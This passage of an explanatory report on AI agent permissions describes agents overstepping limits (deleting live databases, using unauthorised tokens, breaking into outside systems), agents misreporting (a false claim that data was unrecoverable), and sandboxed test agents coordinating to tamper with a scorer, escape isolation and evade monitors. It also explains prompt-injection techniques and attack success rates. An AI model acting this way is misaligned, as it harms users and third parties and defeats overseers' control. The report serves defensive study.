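More recent evidence comes mainly from programmers. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If people use agents more and the share of irreversible actions stays the same, the number of irreversible actions rises.

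Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they examined plans more closely than individual commands.

Many people had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had switched them off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands it runs on their computer.

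On 14 August, Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Like Cursor's Auto-review, it uses an AI model to check actions before they run. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The February figures on how approval varies with user experience therefore reflect a way of working that Anthropic has largely replaced, at least for subscribers who keep the default.

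Anthropic also scored the harm done in real sessions, which is a more direct measure of stakes than a survey of jobs. On its scale, 0 was a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 was something like deleting records from a live database, and 10 was permanent harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. An AI model applied the scale to sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged.

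Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested. With the automatic reviewer, the figure was 2.4%. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. These percentages cover only sessions that already looked suspicious, so the rate across all sessions could be far lower. Still, the harm occurred in a coding tool, and the institute's survey-based method gave most action tools for software development a medium score.

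## How can permissions that look minor add up to a serious power?

Users often give an agent its permissions one at a time, but judging them separately can understate what the agent can do, for three reasons. First, permissions that each seem reasonable, such as reading email, opening web pages and sending messages, can be dangerous in combination. Second, a general tool can substitute for a narrow one that the user withheld. Third, many agents built on one model can all make the same small mistake.

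Any of these permissions can make an agent's own error more harmful. They matter more because of prompt injection, which lets a stranger influence which ones the agent uses.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any page it opens as one sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models follow instructions anywhere in that text and can't reliably distinguish them by source. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like a request from the user, the model may act on it. An attacker therefore doesn't need the user's password if they can put text where the agent will read it.

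Some companies also test "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, calls this jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem. Indirect injection, in which the instructions come from a page, message or file, is the main danger for someone who gives an agent access to their accounts.

An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use only the permissions the agent already has, so each extra tool lets the attacker do more, as Anthropic warns.

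### Three ordinary permissions and a leak

Willison's argument about combinations concerns three abilities:

- access to private data, such as emails or company files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information to the outside world

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to be able to read private data, read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and send data out. Each ability is common and useful, so a user who approves them separately may never notice that the agent has all three.

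A single tool can provide all three abilities, so counting tools doesn't help much. An email account contains private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send replies. Any tool that makes a web request can pass information to the site it contacts, so an agent that seems only to read web pages may already be able to send data to others.

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind. He says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company can do that for its own product, but MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and the developer of a calendar tool can't know that a particular user has also installed a tool that reads strangers' web pages.

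### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's argument into a rule for designers. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three abilities in any one session. Meta widened the last ability to include changing anything, so the rule covers unwanted purchases and deletions as well as leaks. It gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Abilities the agent keeps | Meta's example | What the agent gives up |
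|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content and private data | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Booking or paying without the user's confirmation, and visiting web addresses it has made up itself |
| Untrusted content and outside actions | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | Saved logins and most private information |
| Private data and outside actions | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | Reading anything by authors the company doesn't trust |

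If a task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent can also switch from one pair to another partway through a task. For example, it could research a subject on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal files. The agent remains somewhat useful, although it can't look anything else up afterwards.

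Meta acknowledges that users may approve requests without reading them, and that approval is poorly suited to background work. Dots and Muse both work in the background while their users are away.

Dividing work into sessions can also fail if the agent has a memory. Suppose it saves notes while browsing and reads them a day later, in a session with access to private files and email. The notes could bring a stranger's instruction into that session. The same could happen if two agents shared a folder, even if each agent obeyed the rule.

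A more basic limitation is that the Rule of Two mainly protects against outsiders. Meta's coding agent satisfies the rule, but a misaligned model in that position could wreck the company's live systems without reading any untrusted text. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements other precautions. The rule therefore reduces the risk from misaligned AI less than it first seems to.

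### How often prompt injection succeeds

Meta meant the rule to apply until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Some models have come close in some settings, while others still fail often.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as still a meaningful risk. When Anthropic later tested browser agents running Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder.

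Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from an outside test that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The test has 37 scenarios in which an agent could do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well against several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

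| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. That is unfortunate because computer use also gives an agent an especially wide choice of actions.

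These attacks come from competitions against other models, so new attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might work better. The results also depend on which attacks the test includes. Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts in the results The Decoder reported, but 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report.

*FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The average for the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon and another new Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attacks better than Anthropic's models, although the older Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse, at 22.4%. In Anthropic's system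 card, every Claude model beat Google's best, but the two tests mostly covered different versions. Both companies have commercial interests in their results, PromptArmor in finding weaknesses and Anthropic in reporting improvement.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's results support this, since 33.3% of attacks succeeded against the older model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, another new model, was 99.99% robust to direct attacks but 97.13% robust to indirect ones. Someone who saw only the first figure would expect strangers' instructions to succeed hundreds of times less often than they did in OpenAI's test.

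The number of attempts can matter even more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at computer use in early 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded 98% of the time within 20 attempts. Some scenarios therefore seem to have resisted the kinds of attack that worked in others, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a large advantage.

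These percentages don't measure a particular user's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. Most web pages contain no attack, and products often add safeguards that the tests leave out. Anthropic, for instance, checks both the text that reaches Claude and the actions Claude proposes. If each check independently missed 5% of attacks, the two together would miss 0.25%, but an injection that resembles an ordinary work request might get past both.

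Willison wrote in 2025 that attackers could "easily" trick an agent with all three abilities. That is no longer true of the best models, though it is still true of the weakest ones in PromptArmor's test. His argument about combining abilities still holds, because it is about what an agent could do if an attack succeeded. How much this matters depends on the data. A 0.1% risk may be acceptable for a list of restaurants, but not for a hospital's patient records.

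### When one tool replaces another

Suppose a user decides not to connect an agent to Google Drive but gives it a browser signed in to the same Google account. The agent can still open Drive in the browser, one of the alternative routes Stein describes, and the list of connected apps won't show that it has this access.

Access to an email account can substitute for a password, because many websites let people choose a new password by following a link in an email. An agent that can only read the user's inbox and use a browser that isn't signed in to any accounts may therefore be able to get into the user's shopping accounts, even though neither permission explicitly covers them. A website can prevent this by also requiring a code from the user's phone, unless the agent can get that code too.

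In companies, too, an agent's access can go beyond what it is permitted to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions an agent is authorised to take. A security expert quoted by Fortune (2025) likewise complained that AI browsers give authority to a system without "a clear permission model".

A well-behaved agent will usually stop when it lacks a tool, but not always. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised, and in some cases it started other agents with permission checks disabled. All these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task,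 but that aim gives an agent a reason to look for another route when a tool is missing.

The substitution argument applies mainly to agents with general tools, such as browsers, because an agent with only a narrow tool, such as hotel search, has no other route.

### Half a million agents with a $100 limit

Limits on individual agents can also give a misleading impression of the agents' combined effect. Suppose 500,000 people use shopping agents built on the same model, and each can spend up to $100 a day without asking. Suppose also that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wasting the full $100.

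| | Agents make mistakes independently | All agents share the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | About 50 agents every day | All 500,000 agents, once in 10,000 days |
| Average loss per day | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss on a bad day | About $7,000 | $50 million |

If the mistakes are independent, the number of agents that go wrong will almost always be between 30 and 70. If the agents share a flaw, nothing goes wrong for about 27 years on average, and then they waste $50 million in a day. If the company takes two days to notice and correct the flaw, the loss is $100 million.

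Testing one agent can't distinguish these cases, because the agent has the same error rate in both. Any single user would also see little wrong with the $100 limit, which works as intended throughout.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. They share a model but have different instructions, tools and users, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If a flaw affected only 2% of the agents, the loss would be $1 million a day, still 200 times the average.

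A stranger can deliberately cause a shared mistake. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that one attack in a thousand works nearly every time. The second case would be far worse for a popular model, because the attacker could reuse that one attack on many users.

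Agents can also do harm together without any of them making a mistake. Stein describes "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw their users' money at once and leave a bank short of cash. Each withdrawal might be legal, within the agent's limit and sensible for the customer. People cause bank runs too, but Stein expects agents to act faster and, because their training is similar, often more alike. Agents could also overwhelm government websites or emergency phone lines designed for people.

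Stein says that such risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. There is therefore less evidence for the scale argument than for the combination argument, which security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated in real products.

### What the safeguards cost

The usual reply to all three arguments is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Developers can also give agents separate accounts, restrict them to read-only access, or limit combinations as Meta proposes. Each measure makes an agent less useful, and none fully answers all three arguments.

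| Safeguard | Combination | Substitution | Scale | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Works if the task doesn't need all three abilities | Works if it also rules out general tools | Reduces the loss per agent | The agent gets stuck when a task takes an unexpected turn |
| Separate accounts | Leaves less private data to steal | Works well | Reduces the loss per agent | The user has to forward messages and share files |
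| Read-only access | Stops many actions, but not every leak | Fails if another tool can act | Prevents mass purchases, but not mass leaks | The user has to finish the task |
| Limits on combinations | Works well against outsiders | Works only if designers count everything a general tool can reach | Little effect on shared mistakes | More approvals, or less access to the web or private data |

Least privilege offers the weakest protection for the tasks that people most want to hand over. An email assistant has to read new messages from strangers, search old ones and send replies. These are the three abilities in Willison's argument, so a developer could remove all unnecessary access and still leave everything an attacker needs.

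Leaving out a permission works better for the hotel-booking assistant. Finding a room doesn't require access to the traveller's inbox, so the developer can leave that out and lose very little. If the hotel later emails a question about the arrival time, the traveller will have to answer it.

A separate account would let the assistant handle that question too. The traveller could give it its own email address and a prepaid card with $600 on it. The hotel's messages would go to the assistant, while password resets for the traveller's bank would still go to the personal inbox, which the assistant couldn't open. This protects well against substitution because nobody has to predict which tools the assistant might use. But the assistant couldn't search old emails to find out which hotel the traveller liked last time, and a booking through a new account might not get the traveller's loyalty discount.

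Limiting an agent to read-only access is least inconvenient when the user mainly wants information. A traveller who receives a shortlist of three hotels can book one in a few minutes. The limit is much more inconvenient if the agent is supposed to send 200 invoices, since a person would then have to send them all.

A setting on one user's account can't do much about scale, because no user sees what all the other agents are doing. The company that runs the model does, and a payment network might. Either could pause payments whenever agents built on one model had sent a single shop more than $2 million in an hour. If the half a million agents all bought from that shop by mistake, this limit would hold the first hour's loss to about $2 million, and staff could investigate before lifting the pause.

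Such a cap would also stop legitimate purchases when thousands of fans sent their agents to buy concert tickets as soon as they went on sale. And it would miss a mistake spread across 5,000 shops, since each shop would receive only $10,000.

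## What has gone wrong when agents were given ordinary tasks?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents deleted two companies' live databases and a researcher's email, and broke into the computers of several organisations. The people who set the tasks had little reason to think the work was dangerous. Some wanted an app built, an inbox tidied or a test system repaired. Others were running hacking tests on computers they thought had no internet connection.

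Hacking tests are not ordinary tasks, but the companies that ran these tests expected them to affect no one outside. The tests are therefore the toughest check so far on whether people can recognize a low-stakes deployment when they set one up.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Replit's customers create software by describing what they want. The agent could write code and run commands on the app's database, which held real business contacts. Lemkin had announced a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

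According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The freeze existed only as an instruction, so nothing stopped the agent when it failed to comply. The agent also wrongly said the loss was permanent. A less stubborn user might have believed it and given up on recoverable data.

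### An inbox and a car rental database

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X in February 2026 about a smaller accident. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent running on her own computer, to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval before acting. The agent had been reliable with a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

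The agent started deleting emails. Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so an owner who notices in time can often recover them.

Yue had asked for suggestions, so the agent needed only read access. With that limit, it could not have deleted anything, even if it lost her instruction.

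Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 Crane reported on X that a coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of PocketOS's system when a credential failed. The agent looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let the agent delete stored data at Railway, which hosted the system.

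The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its recent backups. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. Rental businesses lost access to recent bookings while customers were arriving to collect their cars. Railway recovered the data a few days later.

Someone assessing this agent in advance would have seen a routine job in a test system. They would have realised that the live database was at risk only if they had known about a forgotten file and how much a token for web addresses could do. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Operator bought eggs with a card that the user had forgotten was saved.

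### A hacking test at OpenAI

The largest incident began during a safety test at OpenAI, which measures how well its models can break into software so that it can decide what safeguards they need. In July 2026 the company was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access or any approved way to contact the others. The agents could install software packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do.

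The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in the store, and then a way to reach the internet through it. Some later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

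Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve as intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agent that started the board was asking for help with one of them.

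Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But a published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect that the automatic scorer would also check how they obtained the flags, so hundreds of agents worked on fooling the scorer or tampering with it. One agent coordinated the others and handed out assignments, and some risked failing their own exercises to collect information for the rest.

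Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this work and that the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to get around. They could have submitted the flags they already had, so attacking another company brought, in OpenAI's words, "no improvement on evaluation score".

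Other accounts focus more on stolen solutions. The Decoder (2026) reported soon after the disclosure that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, and OpenAI also names the search for solutions as a main cause. These explanations are partly compatible, because Greenblatt found that some agents joined to look for solutions, although more gave the scorer as their reason. The explanations all rely on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain what they did.

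Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but continued. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that message as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The others carried on without them, so the refusals did not protect Hugging Face.

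### What Hugging Face lost, and when OpenAI noticed

The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It closed the security holes, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but it could not recall data that had already left its systems. OpenAI says that some of its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

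The agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking others for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage of the store, which they later rebuild, clearing the board |
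| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The warning from late May did not reach the people leading the response in July, so they rebuilt the store without understanding what the agents had been using it for.

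### Why a sealed test seemed safe

If an agent is sealed off, the worst it can do in a test is produce a misleading score. In Christiano's terms, *ρ* would be close to zero, and it would hardly matter if people took weeks to correct a mistake. Once the agents had a way out, *ρ* included damage to any outside system they could break into, and OpenAI didn't notice until 11 days after the first message on the new board.

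OpenAI's arrangement was somewhat like the offline, regularly reset datacentre that Buhl and colleagues imagined, but weaker, because the sandboxes shared a store that was connected to the internet. Staff performed a kind of reset when they rebuilt the store, but the agents had a new message board almost immediately. The incident shows that a leading AI company can be wrong about whether its isolation is secure. It doesn't refute Buhl and colleagues' argument, which requires secure isolation.

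The agents could also do more than any list of their tools would have shown. OpenAI gave them a sandbox and a package store, and they obtained internet access and other people's credentials on their own. When an agent is this good at finding security flaws, a list of its tools shows only the minimum it can do.

Stein described the dangers of many agents acting at once as mostly theoretical, in a study based on data up to February 2026. Five months later, hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries and done things that none of them could have done alone. People testing a single agent would probably not have predicted this.

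The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. About 7% of those transcripts contained small experiments in which an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about the main events because Hugging Face detected the break-in independently.

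### Claude in a test with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and the company reported a fourth in September. In all four, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. The connection was open because Anthropic and the company that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

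| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abort the task but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter its database | The package library removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it |
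| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three organisations affected. Neither had noticed anything. It is unclear whether the company that lost records to Opus 4.7 was able to restore them.

These agents did not have to break out of anything, and each worked alone. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also blames Claude's recklessness and its biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue.

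Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with some of the evidence changed:

- Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it generally went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.
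- The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic had in effect told Claude, wrongly, that the setting was low-stakes, and Claude used this to explain away signs of real harm. The label may therefore have increased the risk. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

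The same problem affected a new monitor that Anthropic ran on the old transcripts. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents in the first report. Other monitors, designed to block actions during tests, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

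Newer models do better, but not well enough to settle whether such deployments are low-stakes. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Mistakes, manipulation and unauthorised routes

The incidents have different causes, which call for different remedies.

An agent can misunderstand its situation or lose track of an instruction, as OpenClaw did with Yue's inbox. Backups, narrow permissions and software-enforced confirmation limit the damage. More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes.

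None of these incidents required an attacker, unlike the prompt injections that security researchers have demonstrated. The closest case was the "GO" message, which came from another agent that had no authority to give permission. OpenAI has begun training its models to distrust such instructions.

Sometimes an agent understands its task but completes it, or tries to, in a way nobody has authorised. The PocketOS agent did this when it used a token meant for something else, and the agents at OpenAI did it on a much larger scale. It helps if other systems refuse the action, and if the agent has an acceptable way to give up. A filter for prompt injections would not help, because the agent is pursuing the task its user set.

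An agent's willingness to give up matters because impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at both companies. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel room in Lisbon for under $80 on a weekend when the cheapest costs $140. A good agent would report that there isn't one, but a very persistent agent might book a room using a discount meant for employees of a company the traveller doesn't work for.

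The causes can also overlap. Opus 4.7 mistakenly assumed the real company was part of its exercise, but attacking without checking was also reckless. The Replit agent may have misunderstood the freeze or disregarded it, and we can't tell which from Lemkin's account.

### How far the cases apply to everyday use

We know about these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents fail. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as serious as the four it had reported, but many of those agents would have had no chance to reach the internet. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, at least 1% of the agents used the message board. A traveller can't use either company's rate to estimate how likely a booking agent is to misbehave.

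Most of the known losses were also limited. Replit's and PocketOS's databases were recovered, and Hugging Face's public models appear to have been unharmed. Some of that was luck, since PocketOS depended on another company being able to retrieve its data.

A break-in is more likely in a hacking test than during an ordinary errand because the company tells the agent to attack something, runs it without the usual safeguards, and repeats the test thousands of times. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but their reasons are plausible.

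The PocketOS case is a reason not to take too much comfort from this. The agent was doing a routine job in a commercial product and still went looking for a credential nobody had given it. It made the same kind of choice as the agents at OpenAI, though it did far less damage.

Published cases probably also leave out many failures, since two of the organisations Claude broke into did not know about it. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In September, METR's president argued to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). If the logs also recorded how many tasks agents completed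 without trouble, researchers could estimate how often ordinary errands go wrong.

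## Why do banks and shops block some agents and admit others?

A user can give an agent a password, but the bank or shop that runs the account can still block the agent. In autumn 2026 several large American companies began blocking agents. Some of them also built their own ways for agents to connect, which allow fewer actions than a customer's login. At least one broker gave agents much more freedom. What an assistant like Muse can do therefore depends partly on where its user banks and shops.

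### How the blocks spread

Amazon blocked Muse from its store on the evening of 20 September, the month Meta launched it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined an earlier request from Amazon to exclude the store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse does store passwords, though Meta says the agent never sees them.

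JPMorgan Chase followed on 13 October, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson said that JPMorgan turns away agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports open banking, in which a bank shares data with another company if the customer agrees. Muse users can already connect financial accounts this way through a company called Plaid. JPMorgan therefore objects mainly to agents signing in as the customer, and much less to agents knowing the customer's balance.

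Charles Schwab, a large American broker, announced a similar block in the same week. In *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, Cohen (2026) quotes its chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying that a particular agent might try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week. Wurster thought the number was low because few clients wanted to give agents their logins. Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, so the number could also be low because some agents get through unnoticed.

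Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platform, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wanted a person involved in authorising any transfer before the money leaves. In early November the bank warned customers never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents.

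On 22 October the news site Axios reported that major American banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to have exceeded their instructions. Customers had given these agents their logins, even though many banks require customers to sign in themselves. Some agents had also contacted bank call centres. Axios relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, as EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Axios named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The report gives banks reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how often agents disobey their users.

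United Airlines also announced restrictions on 11 November. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the airline said it would keep unauthorised personal agents off its website and app and stop them from booking through travel agencies. It was worried about unintended purchases, changes to accounts and the use of customers' air miles. It also pointed out that passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. An agent can give that confirmation without knowing what is in the bags.

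United's ban may be broader than these dangers require. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that its wording could also cover tools that search for flights a traveller can book with miles. A tool that only searches can't spend the miles or check anyone in.

### The routes that companies control

Several financial companies let agents in on their own terms:

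| Company | What outside agents may do | What the company rules out |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Receive data the customer has agreed to share | Signing in with the customer's credentials |
| Schwab | Connect through routes Schwab controls, which some clients use to trade | Signing in as the client, moving money |
| Scalable Capital | Analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades the user approves | Making payments, withdrawing money |
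| Robinhood | Trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval of each one | Not established |

Schwab wants outside models to connect through its own MCP server so that Schwab can choose which tools they use. A model could look up a client's balance or Schwab's investment research, but it would have no tool for transferring money. The limits also vary with the user. Schwab's link to Claude for financial advisers is read-only, while some of its clients already trade through AI models.

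This route limits agents only if Schwab also blocks them from logging in to its website, because an agent that could log in could make the transfer there instead.

An agent banned from moving money can still take some serious actions. Suppose an agent with permission to trade sells a client's $50,000 portfolio and puts everything into one company, and the shares then fall by 40%. The client loses $20,000 although no money has left the account. Scalable Capital, a German bank that opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, deals with this by having the user approve every trade.

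By contrast, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, announced in May that customers could let outside agents buy shares and pay by credit card without approving each transaction themselves. A customer who wants an agent to react to the market at 3 a.m. may find this much more useful than Schwab's arrangement. But the customer can catch a bad trade only after the agent has made it, and may not be able to reverse it at the same price.

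The same agent can therefore be fairly harmless at one broker and quite dangerous at another.

### Who sets the action space?

These choices reflect a disagreement about who should decide what an agent can do. It could be the service, which chooses which tools to offer and which logins to accept; the user, who chooses which credentials to share; or the agent's maker, as when OpenAI trained Operator to refuse bank transfers.

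Each party knows something that the others don't. If an agent tries to sell $20,000 of a client's shares, the broker can enforce a limit whatever the agent does, but it can't tell whether the client asked for a sale or just a price. The client knows, but may be asleep. The agent's maker may have a record of both the request and the attempted sale, so it is well placed to spot a mismatch. But the maker's safeguards are imperfect, and it can loosen them in the next version without asking the broker.

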